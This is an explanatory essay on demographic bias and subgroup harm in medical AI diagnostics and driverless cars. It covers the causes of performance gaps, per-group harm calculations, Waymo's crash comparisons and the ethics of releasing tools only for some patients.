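*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 diagnostic puzzles. Each puzzle had eight versions that differed only in the patient's stated sex and race or ethnicity. The researchers found ten significant differences in accuracy between groups with a basic prompt, and none when they asked the models to reason step by step.

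Accuracy was significantly lower for one racial or ethnic group in ten instances, and in four of them that group was Black patients. If those instances had been spread at random among the four groups, Black patients would still have had four or more about 22% of the time. So the study is better evidence that a patient's stated identity can change the answer than that Black patients are the worst affected.

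Changing the prompt is an easy fix, but all three models now have successors, and a hospital would have to repeat the test on the model it uses. The test cases were also prepared for experts, so they cannot show how the models perform when patients describe their own symptoms. Someone who asks a chatbot for health advice at home may leave out an important symptom, and how well people describe their symptoms may vary with age, education and language.

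People also show chatbots photographs. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a review, describes a 2025 test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The chatbot was significantly less accurate for melanoma on darker skin. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested ChatGPT and three skin apps on 34 images per skin-tone group. The four tools named the right condition 25% of the time on the lightest skin and 18% on the darkest. That difference could be due to chance, but accuracy was low even on the lightest skin.

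### Five causes

Petersen (2023) argues in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that a shortage of training examples, the usual explanation for performance gaps between patient groups, is only one of several causes, and that a model does not necessarily perform worse for a group with few examples.

A shortage of training examples from one group does harm when an accurate model would have to treat the groups differently. Training makes many small adjustments to the model, each meant to lower the average error across all examples. Suppose 95% of the examples come from group A and 5% from group B, and an adjustment would cut A's error rate by 1 point while raising B's by 10. The average error would fall by 0.45 points, so training tends to make the adjustment. If the groups were the same size, the average would rise by 4.5 points and training would tend not to make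 it.

Sometimes a group is missing altogether from the training data. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested a commercial tool designed for adults on children and found that it did worse at ages 2 to 6 than at 7 to 14. Small children have a large thymus, a gland near the heart, and the tool may mistake its shadow for an enlarged heart. Radiologists can tell the two apart, so the information is in the image, and training on young children's X-rays should help.

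More training examples help much less when the measurement is worse for one group. Ultrasound weakens as it passes through fat, so abdominal scans of obese patients tend to be less clear. Suppose a tumour shows up on 95% of scans of thin patients who have one, but on only 75% of scans of obese patients who do. The other 25% look just like scans of obese patients without a tumour. A model can flag all of these lookalike scans or none of them, but it cannot tell which patients have a tumour, however many scans it has trained on. A better scanner or a different test might be able to distinguish them.

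A biased label is harder to notice, because the model can look accurate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the classic example, a risk score that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were, and Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

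In an example with invented figures, two patients are equally ill. One sees doctors often and costs $10,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and costs $7,000. The model predicts both costs correctly, but the programme only admits patients above $8,000, so the second patient gets no help. More data would only make the model better at predicting the lower cost. Testing the model against actual costs would not reveal this problem, so a team has to compare the scores with a direct measure of health.

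Labels can be biased in diagnosis too. Dermatologists label many of the training images, and if they make more mistakes on dark skin, the model learns those mistakes. If the same doctors label the test images, the model is marked correct when it repeats their mistakes. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) looked for label problems in chest X-rays by comparing eight radiologists' readings for 500 patients. The radiologists disagreed about equally often in every patient group, and the paper concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause of the performance gaps between groups. That is reasonable for random errors, but the comparison would miss errors the radiologists share, because they would agree on those readings.

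In some patients the disease is harder to see. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy: subgroup performance and threshold calibration of AI-assisted chest radiography*, review tools that screen for tuberculosis and note that the disease can be less visible on the X-rays of some people with HIV. Much of what an X-ray shows in tuberculosis is damage from the body's immune response. HIV weakens that response, so a patient can have active disease and a nearly normal X-ray. The model will then miss the disease even if the image is sharp and the label is correct, so these patients need a laboratory test.

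Moving a model to a different hospital can also create a gap. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many training images labeled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. *CLARiTy* (2025) cites an earlier study in which a model had learned to associate the two. Such a model will do well on patients who already have a drain and badly on those who still need a diagnosis. If a second hospital takes more of its X-rays before treatment, the model will miss more cases there. If women at that hospital wait longer for a drain than men do, missed cases will increase more for women.

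### When more data helps

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues tested how much a group gains from a larger share of the training data. They took models for chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments and trained each further on eleven versions of a dataset, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total size the same.

Including a group in a model's extra training improved accuracy for some groups but not others. A model that looked for fluid around the lungs was equally accurate on older patients whether its extra training included only older patients or none. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its extra training included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the original data nor the model's poor performance on it reliably predicted whether the group would benefit.

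The difference in how the model represents the two groups internally did predict it. Alloula and colleagues illustrate this with a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. Training it only on red digits doesn't hurt its performance on green ones, because colour is irrelevant to the task. But training it only on digits under five does hurt its performance on higher digits, because it can't learn from a 3 that 7 is odd.

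The paper measures the separation between groups, ε, among patients with the same diagnosis. It is the largest difference between the groups' chances of falling in any given region of the model's internal space, so 0 means the groups overlap completely and 1 means they do not overlap at all. If the internal representation stays fixed, changing the groups' shares of the training data can change either group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. For example, if ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by half a percentage point, rebalancing can change a group's accuracy by at most 4.5 points. More data may not help even when ε is large.

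In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by imaging view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by two or three points. Yet researchers seldom study non-demographic groups like these. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI and found that 66 defined groups by demographics and only 4 by hospital or scanner.

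Data on women or Black patients may still be worth the money, because Alloula and colleagues only changed the mix of groups within a fixed amount of data and did not test what happens when a hospital adds thousands of new scans. Most of their models had also already been trained on data from every group, and the effects were up to ten times steeper in models trained from scratch or retrained in full. They also used coarse groups, such as white and non-white.

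Patients with different skin tones may need separately trained models. King (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, found that lesion models trained on one range of skin tones generally outperformed a single model trained on a balanced mixture. Training on equal numbers of images may not make accuracy equal, however. Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, trained separate models on equal numbers of images of lighter and darker skin, and the model for darker skin was still less accurate. That could mean a harder task or poorer photographs, but with only 150 images in each set, it could also be chance.

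### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on the Boston data, many of them with methods designed to remove gaps between groups. The methods worked when the models were tested on the Boston data. With ordinary training, the miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults, and some of the methods closed that gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

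The researchers then tried the models on X-rays from other hospitals. They looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis with a characteristic such as age or race, and asked whether models that were fairer in Boston were also fairer elsewhere. This clearly tended to be true in eight combinations, and the link was weak in three. In the other five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

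At Stanford, one model wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate, 0.1 percentage points apart. In Boston, the same model's error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, widening the gap to 3.2 points. The gap widened because the Boston hospital's patients and images differed from Stanford's in ways that affected women more.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied how to choose a model when a developer has data from only one hospital. Choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about a patient's age, sex or race gave fairer results at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap between patient groups at the original hospital. A plausible reason is that the links between those characteristics and disease vary from one hospital to another. The rule has exceptions because some characteristics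 do affect disease, as sex does for breast cancer.

The 2025 CheXzero study found a similar reversal. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional model on the Boston data, but generally larger gaps on four outside datasets. A hospital in Spain that relied on the Boston figures could have bought the less fair model. It would have to test both on its own patients to learn which was fairer, and a small hospital may have too few patients from some groups to get a clear answer.

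### When the choice of model changes the prediction

Models that are about equally accurate overall can give the same patient different predictions. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. A patient's care can therefore depend on which of these models the hospital happened to choose.

Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, looked for groups in which this matters most. The data covered more than 250,000 intensive-care admissions, and the task was to predict who would die in hospital. Adu Bonsu compared two kinds of model, a random forest and a logistic regression, in 158 groups of patients. An index combined the disagreement between the models with the group's death rate:

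V = 0.25D + 0.25S + 0.5DS

D is the difference between the models' AUROC scores in the group, divided by 0.30, and S is 1 − e^(−3m), where m is the group's death rate. If 10% of a group die and the scores differ by 0.06, V is 0.14. If the scores are equal, V falls to 0.06 rather than zero, because the death rate also contributes to V.

The index ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals, and Adu Bonsu concludes that each hospital should run its own audit. The advice is sensible, but the range probably exaggerates how much model disagreement differs between hospitals. Some of the variation reflects differences in death rates, and a hospital needed only 50 test patients to be included. In the paper's simulations, disagreement was falsely detected 61% of the time in groups of 25 patients where there was no real disagreement.

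The random forest scored 0.802 and the logistic regression 0.753. This difference exceeds the study's limit of 0.02, so some of the disagreement between the models may only show that one is worse. The ranking of groups was also unstable, with almost no correlation between two portions of the data. None of the 158 groups met the full test for high priority.

The best-supported result concerns heart patients. Among the 10% of patients that each model rated most at risk, the random forest predicted an average death risk of 45%, but 54% died. The logistic regression predicted 25%, but 40% died. A hospital that reserved extra monitoring for patients with a predicted risk above 30% could therefore treat many patients differently depending on which model it used.

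For any group that meets the test, Adu Bonsu proposes collecting more data, applying a statistical adjustment called shrinkage in the meantime, or restricting the model's use until someone has evaluated it further. Shrinkage pulls a small group's noisy result towards the average for similar groups. This makes the audit's results more stable but does not change any patient's prediction, so only a restriction protects patients while the hospital investigates.

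### How long a repair will take

Each cause has its own repair. The waits below are rough estimates and leave out regulatory approval.

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Repair | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Misses keep falling as the team adds the group's data | Collect more and retrain | Months if hospitals already hold the scans, years if the group is rare |
| Noisier measurement | Experts also fail, and the scans are unclear | A better scanner or another test | Often years, and impossible with the present inputs |
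| Biased label | The results change when checked against biopsies or later health | Train on a better label | Months if the records contain one, years if patients need following up |
| Harder task | Experts also fail, though the scans are clear | Add another test | Impossible with the present inputs |
| Different hospital | The gap appears only after the move | Adjust or retrain on local data | Months, and again at each new site |

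The quickest repairs change only a small part of the model. Rikhye and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their skin model, with added examples of rarer conditions. The share of cases in which the right diagnosis was among its top three rose from 74% to 86% on clinicians' photographs and from 71% to 84% on patients' own. Retraining the whole model did no better. But a quickly repaired model can still perform poorly. Kunwor and colleagues found that a dermatology model needed only ten labelled examples per category to get close to its best accuracy on unfamiliar diseases, but that accuracy was only 41%.

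Petersen regards finding the cause as the least developed part of the field, and several causes can act at once. A developer who says more data will fix the problem can at least test that claim by training the model on a quarter, then half, then all of the group's existing examples. If the miss rate falls from 20% to 15% to 11%, more data will probably lower it further. If it falls only from 20% to 19.5% to 19.4%, waiting for more of the same data will not help those patients.

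## Comparing each group's outcome with and without the system

A gap in error rates shows which group gets the worse service, but not whether that group would be better off without it. That depends on the baseline, and it takes one calculation per group:

change in harm = exposure × (rate of harm with the system − rate of harm at baseline)

Exposure is the number of patients, the miles driven, or another measure of the opportunities for harm. A negative result means the group suffers less harm with the system. The sum of all the groups' results is the change in total harm.

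### Ten thousand patients

In an invented example, 10,000 patients have a disease, 9,000 of them in group A and 1,000 in group B. Doctors alone find 80% of the cases in A and 75% in B. A new tool would raise detection in A to 90%. Detection in B would fall to 65% in case 1 and rise to 78% in case 2.

| Cases found | Group A | Group B | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 7,200 | 750 | 7,950 | none |
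| Case 1, tool for everyone | 8,100 | 650 | 8,750 | +800 |
| Case 1, tool for A only | 8,100 | 750 | 8,850 | +900 |
| Case 2, tool for everyone | 8,100 | 780 | 8,880 | +930 |
| Case 2, tool for A only | 8,100 | 750 | 8,850 | +900 |

In case 1, releasing the system to everyone is a risk transfer. It finds 800 more cases than delaying would, but group B loses 100 diagnoses that its doctors would have made. In case 2, both groups gain, although the gap between them widens from 5 points to 12. If a hospital withheld the tool from group B because it works less well there, group B would lose 30 diagnoses. Withholding it from everyone to keep the gap at 5 points would be levelling down.

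In both cases the tool does worse for one group than for others, but only in case 1 does it leave that group worse off than having no tool. If a group does worse with the tool than without it, the hospital has a reason to keep the tool away from that group, or to add a human check, until someone fixes the tool. If a group benefits but gains less than others, the hospital should use the tool for that group and press the developer to close the gap.

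A tool can perform equally well for two groups and still harm one of them. Suppose it finds 80% of cases in both groups, where doctors alone would find 75% in group A and 85% in group B. An audit that compared the groups' miss rates would find no disparity, but the tool would find 50 fewer cases per 1,000 in group B than doctors alone would.

The calculation should also include false positives, weighted by the harm they do. If the tool in case 2 also sent 900 more healthy people in group B for a biopsy, there would be 30 needless biopsies for each of the 30 extra diagnoses. Whether group B is better off would then depend on how bad a needless biopsy is compared with a missed case, which is a medical and personal judgement.

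Group B's figures will usually be less certain because the group is smaller. If the 75% and 65% came from separate samples of 100 patients each, the 10-point drop would have a margin of error of almost 13 points. The tool might be anywhere from 23 points worse than the doctors to 3 points better. Testing the tool and the doctors on the same patients would usually narrow that range.

### Mistakes in sorting people

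The figure of 900 extra cases found in case 1 depends on the hospital sorting everyone correctly. If it wrongly excludes 5% of A and wrongly includes 10% of B, excluding the 450 patients from A means finding 45 fewer cases, and including the 100 from B means finding 10 fewer. Selective deployment then finds 845 more cases than delay, which is still better than release to everyone.

That advantage disappears if the hospital wrongly excludes 10% of A. At 15%, selective deployment finds 755 more cases than delay and 45 fewer than release to everyone. But group B loses 100 diagnoses under release to everyone, compared with 10 under selective deployment. Release to everyone then has the best total but is the worst option for B, and further calculation can't settle which option to choose.

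### Positive risk balance and the cost of waiting

The usual safety test for automated vehicles is based only on total harm, which must be no higher than it would be with human drivers. Engineers call this positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the idea to a German government ethics commission, which in 2017 made licensing conditional on "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The German car industry in particular adopted this as its measure of acceptable safety.

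In the same year Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, argued that waiting for much safer driverless cars would lead to more deaths. They modelled 500 scenarios of how the cars might arrive, spread and improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. They compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reported that early release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

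This result arises because a car that is already slightly safer saves some lives while it improves, and because, in the model, cars improve faster once they are in use. Kalra called waiting for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good" in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

The argument is sound for total harm, if the cars are safer. But a 10% reduction in deaths is nearly impossible to confirm. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that was 10% safer would have to drive about 28 billion miles, with about 350 deaths, before a 95% confidence interval excluded zero improvement. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, a pace at which 28 billion miles would take well over a century. A regulator who applied the 10% rule would have to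 rely on less serious crashes, simulation and engineering judgement.

The argument also leaves out who bears the harm. In case 1, if 10,000 new patients come forward each year, a year's delay means 900 fewer diagnoses in group A and 100 more in group B. The effect of waiting is therefore a strong reason to release the tool to group A but no reason to release it to group B. The same applies to a driverless car that is safer for its passengers but more dangerous for children.

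Koopman and Widen also address a more aggressive argument, that society should accept extra deaths now to get safe cars sooner. They worry that this would transfer risk from future road users to present ones, for a benefit that might never arrive. Kalra and Groves did not need to argue for accepting extra deaths, since even their earliest release date assumed a car better than the average driver.

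### Why a lower total may not be enough

Koopman and Widen, who is a law professor at the University of Miami, accept positive risk balance as a necessary condition. They deny that it is sufficient, and propose six criteria that a driverless car should meet together:

- Total harm is no higher than with human drivers, in a comparison that matches the driving conditions and the safety features of the vehicles.
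- The car transfers as little risk as possible between groups, and none on balance to vulnerable or disadvantaged ones.
- It almost never drives in a way that would be negligent in a human, and it copes well when other people break the rules. Courts judge the case in front of them, so a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide".
- The developer follows the industry's own safety standards. Reliable figures on deaths come only after hundreds of millions of miles, so confidence before release has to come largely from good engineering practice.
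- No single behaviour, such as rolling through stop signs, creates an unreasonable risk.
- The developer deals with ethical questions, such as whether to test prototypes in poor neighbourhoods, how much to disclose about crashes, and whether a safety driver will take the blame for the company's failings.

The criterion on single behaviours matches how the American regulator, NHTSA, works. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that NHTSA orders recalls for specific defects and has not historically weighed a vehicle's net risk. A company can therefore have an excellent overall record and still have to recall its cars for passing stopped school buses.

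A limit on total harm does not prevent a system from shifting risk from one group to another, so risk transfer needs its own criterion. Koopman and Widen quote the engineer Noah Goodall's example of driverless cars that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Goodall thought this might be unacceptable despite the net saving of 900 lives. The European Commission's 2020 ethics report went further and recommended that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total harm falls.

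In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines robotaxis that eliminate rider deaths but triple the risk to pedestrians. About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022, out of roughly 40,000 road deaths a year. If pedestrian deaths tripled and all other road deaths stopped, total deaths would fall by about 17,000, but pedestrian deaths would rise by about 15,000. Koopman adds that the pedestrians might be people who could not afford a robotaxi ride.

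In a harsher version, deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing hit by a speeding robotaxi that ran a red light. Koopman stresses that both scenarios are hypothetical and uses them only to show that safety involves more than total deaths.

They do show that, but much of Koopman's case is a prediction that the public would not accept such cars. People can be wrong to reject something, and the 30,000 people who would have survived with the cars would die without them. A better reason for a rule against risk transfer is that the pedestrians get none of the benefit and cannot refuse the risk. The rule is also easier to defend when the developer can prevent the transfer with few lives lost elsewhere. In case 1, following the rule loses no diagnoses if the hospital can sort patients accurately, but 800 if it cannot sort them at all and has to delay.

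A strict reading of the rule would block almost any change to a car's software, because a critic who divides road users into small enough groups will find one that the change makes worse off. Koopman's 2026 wording is more workable than the European one because it forbids only a "substantive" increase in risk to an "identifiable" group. The regulator still has to choose the groups and decide how large an increase counts as substantive, and should do both before seeing the crash data.

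Koopman's 2026 list has eight constraints on driverless cars. One is that they should not make the transport system as a whole more dangerous, for example by drawing people away from buses. Each constraint sets a minimum, and exceeding one does not make up for missing another. A fleet that is much safer than human drivers overall is still not allowed to endanger children. Once a fleet meets all the minimums, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

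### A driverless fleet compared with human drivers

The largest published comparison covers 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo compares the number of crashes it had to report to NHTSA with an estimate, based on police records, of the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault and injuries to anyone involved, but it excludes freeways. The ranges in the table come from the usual formula for rare events and treat the human figures as exact.

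| Crashes causing injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

Across all types, the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

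These figures show no risk transfer from car occupants to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. All three groups are much better off than at baseline, and pedestrians gain more than most, which is the reverse of Koopman's scenario.

The rear-end crashes show again why the two tests differ. Waymo's cars have about half as many of them as human drivers would. But they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and would make up only about a sixth of the human drivers', because Waymo reduced other types of crashes even more. Someone who looked only at the mix of crashes might wrongly conclude that Waymo's cars are dangerously prone to rear-end crashes.

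For most companies, outsiders have data only on the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares this mix for driverless vehicles and human drivers, using reports from every company that files them with NHTSA. The comparison needs no mileage data, but it cannot establish whether any type of crash has become more or less frequent. If a company's cars had every type of crash twice as often as human drivers, including hitting pedestrians, the comparison would show no difference.

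Waymo chose the method, so independent checks matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own injury figure.

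Waymo's cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The city figures are rough because the whole calculation used only 64 driverless crashes. IIHS could not make this comparison for Cruise, Zoox or any other company because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

Waymo also raises its human benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion that Waymo reduces injury crashes does not depend on it.

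### Children

Waymo's published comparison has no separate figure for children or any other age group. Its 93% reduction for pedestrians is an average over adults and children, so it doesn't show whether children are safer around these cars, or by how much.

The small number of crashes limits how much worse Waymo could have been for children. Suppose children would have been the victims in 10% of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected with human drivers, or about nine. Even if all seven of Waymo's pedestrian crashes had injured a child, children would not have been worse off than with human drivers. If the share were 5%, human drivers would have injured about five children, and seven would be an increase. Both percentages are invented, and whether children could have been worse off with Waymo depends on the real one.

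Two numbers would therefore answer most of the question: how many of the seven crashes injured a child, and how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles. The seven presumably include the January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car struck a child. With nine such crashes expected of human drivers, a count of three or fewer for Waymo would show at the usual 95% level that its cars injure fewer children than human drivers do. Waymo knows the details of each of its crashes, and police records generally give a victim's age.

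A fair comparison would also need to account for the time of day, because children are mostly out in daylight. If robotaxis do more of their driving late in the evening than other cars do, they meet fewer children per mile, and a low count would partly reflect when they drive. Waymo cannot currently correct for this because its figures for human mileage are annual averages.

When a Waymo car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the company's injury figures don't change. Koopman still counts this as a safety problem. That is sensible for a rare group, because measuring the risk from injuries would require waiting until enough children had been hurt. The same gap in the evidence exists for wheelchair users and people with dark skin.

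### Choosing the baseline

Suppose that average drivers have four crashes per million miles, careful drivers have two, and a driverless system has three. The system crashes 25% less often than average drivers and 50% more often than careful ones. If it replaces equal numbers of both, the total number of crashes stays the same.

Cruise announced that its cars had 65% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Its benchmark, one human crash every 15,414 miles, came from a study of leased ride-hail cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) instead used the crashes that Uber reported to California's regulator for trips in San Francisco. Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than those Uber drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often.

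Both benchmarks have faults. Chen and Shladover think the leased-car study may have counted some crashes twice, which would make Cruise look better by comparison. Their own Uber figures come from 2020, a pandemic year, and the driverless ones from 2022 and 2023. Uber's drivers may also have left minor crashes unreported, which would make Cruise look worse. Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small for a conclusion about safety either way. Even so, people who read only Cruise's announcement would not have learned that the result depended on which ride-hail drivers Cruise was compared with.

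The choice of baseline involves several separate questions.

A comparison with human drivers depends on where those people drive. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. Waymo reports similar rates of injury crashes for its cars in San Francisco and Phoenix, 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. It therefore reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. Against the Phoenix benchmark, the San Francisco reduction would be only 66%. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quoted in June 2026, praised the company's attention to such problems.

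Comparing a robotaxi with human drivers also depends on which cars the humans drive. A new robotaxi has automatic emergency braking, and many older cars do not. Koopman and Widen warn that the braking could make a fleet look safe even if its driving software is worse than a person in the same car. They cite Goodall's analysis of a driver-assistance feature that still needs a human at the wheel. After adjustment, cars crashed an estimated 11% more often with the feature on than with it off, though they crashed much less often than the average American car either way. For Waymo, the age of the human drivers' cars seems to matter little. In an insurance study that Swiss Re carried out with the company, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

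The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Some would rather compare a robotaxi with a sober and attentive driver, since the law requires everyone to drive that way. Waymo uses such a driver as a benchmark in simulations but says it cannot do so for crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo's margin over the average is large enough that the result for injury crashes would reverse only if careful drivers were more than five times as safe as average ones.

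Another possible, lower standard is to accept a system that drives as well as an average 18-year-old, since the law lets 18-year-olds drive. Koopman objects that young drivers are a small share of those on the road and soon get better. A city where every car drove like an 18-year-old would be more dangerous than cities are today, and might stay so for years.

The comparison depends on how passengers would have travelled without the system. Waymo argues that its cars could cause a net increase in crashes only if they raised total mileage by more than 80%. Waymo's own injury rates imply a larger margin, since its cars could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. But a passenger who would have taken the bus adds a robotaxi journey to the road without removing a car. For that passenger the baseline is a bus, which is much safer than a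 car driven by a human. Koopman therefore prefers to count deaths per head of population instead of per mile.

In medicine, the baseline should be the doctor the patient would actually see. Group B's baseline of 75% in case 1 was based on everyone seeing a competent specialist. If only half of the group sees one in time, and the other half sees a less experienced clinician who finds 45% of cases, the baseline falls to 60%. The tool finds 65%, so it would give group B 50 more diagnoses instead of 100 fewer. Such a shortage is plausible in England, which has a backlog of dermatology appointments.

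Averaging over all of group B hides another risk transfer. The patients who now see a specialist would be worse off if the tool replaced the specialist. The hospital would do best to keep the specialists for the 500 patients who can see one and use the tool for the other 500. That would find 700 of the group's cases, compared with 650 with the tool for everyone and 600 without it. If the hospital could hire enough specialists for the whole group, it would find 750, so it should not treat the shortage as permanent just because the tool would improve on current results.

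## Delay for everyone, release to everyone, or release to some

When no option is best for everyone, knowing who gains and who loses does not settle which one to choose. Most published arguments about this choice concern medical tools that lack data on some patients, and many respond to Vandersluis and Savulescu, who defended selective deployment in 2024. They used two examples, a breast cancer tool for women and a Google app for skin conditions, and their argument works better for the first.

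### A breast cancer tool for women

The Cambridge tool predicts how a patient with breast cancer is likely to fare under different treatments, but its developers built it without data on men. Such data are scarce because in the United States about 100 women get the disease for every man who does. Results from women are also hard to apply to men, because men have different hormones and the disease shows itself differently in them. The tool excludes men, who were already 35% more likely than women to die of the disease.

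Vandersluis and Savulescu give four reasons for releasing the tool before it works for men. Women with breast cancer need help now, and releasing the tool leaves men's care unchanged. Extending it to men using the few male records available could have led it to recommend the wrong treatments for them and might have made it less accurate for women. Finally, withholding the tool until it worked for men would have been levelling down, because it would have denied many women a benefit without helping any men in the meantime.

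This is convincing, largely because nobody could have quickly produced the missing records for the men's version. A tool that predicts survival has to learn from patients whom doctors have followed for years.

### A skin app with little data on dark skin

DermAssist identifies skin conditions from a user's photographs. Google published results for the underlying model in 2020. In 2021 the app became a Class I medical device in the European Union, where makers certify their own products in that class. Vandersluis and Savulescu describe this as a release to patients of all skin tones in Europe, although The Verge found in 2023 that the phrase "limited release" was still on Google's website.

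The model covered 26 conditions, but its data included only 46 training samples and one validation sample of the darkest skin type, so many conditions had no examples on such skin. Google said it had gathered more data before launch, but Vandersluis and Savulescu found no public figures on how the app performed in use. They therefore discuss a hypothetical case in which the app helps light-skinned people with melanoma and may harm dark-skinned ones.

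Their answer depends on whether the app leaves dark-skinned users better or worse off overall. It may give them many false alarms and still send more of those with melanoma to a specialist. If that benefits them on balance, Google should release the app to everyone, with accurate error rates for each group. If the app harms them on balance, there is a strong argument for offering it only to light-skinned users while Google urgently collects the missing data.

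Whether extra false alarms are worth it depends on how common the disease is. Suppose that in every group the app finds an extra 30% of melanomas and wrongly flags an extra 10% of healthy people. Among 100,000 light-skinned users with 150 melanomas, it finds 45 more cancers, with about 220 false alarms for each. Among 100,000 dark-skinned users with 5 melanomas, it finds one or two more, with over 6,000 false alarms for each. These figures are invented, but melanoma is much rarer in dark skin, so an equally accurate app could still not be worth using for dark-skinned users. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction* (2025) looks at fairness in terms of each group's net benefit, which is the value of the cases found minus the harm of false alarms.

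Vandersluis and Savulescu attach conditions to selective deployment. The developer must tell the excluded patients why the tool leaves them out and when they can expect that to change. Those patients should get easier, subsidised access to human diagnosis, from professionals better trained in how disease looks on different skin types. A regulator should check that there is a good scientific reason for leaving anyone out, and that the plan to include them is adequate and on time.

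### What a delay would have to achieve

One argument for delay is that an app for light skin would first help light-skinned patients, who already do better when they get melanoma. The shortage of data on dark skin is partly a result of past wrongs. Dark-skinned patients have had less access to care, and abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiments gave them reason to distrust medical research, so fewer of them appear in the data that developers use. An app that leaves them out because of missing data adds to their disadvantage. Idan, Celi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Augmented intelligence should be good for medicine* that AI may make medicine's existing inequities permanent.

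*EthicsMH* (2025), a set of test questions on the ethics of mental-health AI, includes a similar choice about a diagnostic tool and marks delay as correct. The reference answer mentions possible harm to underserved racial groups but not the harm to patients who would have to wait. The options don't include releasing the tool only for some patients.

Vandersluis and Savulescu think an app only for light skin differs from an emergency room that turns dark-skinned people away. They reason that a hospital could end that exclusion by changing its policy, but no policy can produce an accurate app from data that do not exist. They admit that the distinction is not clean, since the data may be missing because nobody tried hard enough to reach dark-skinned patients.

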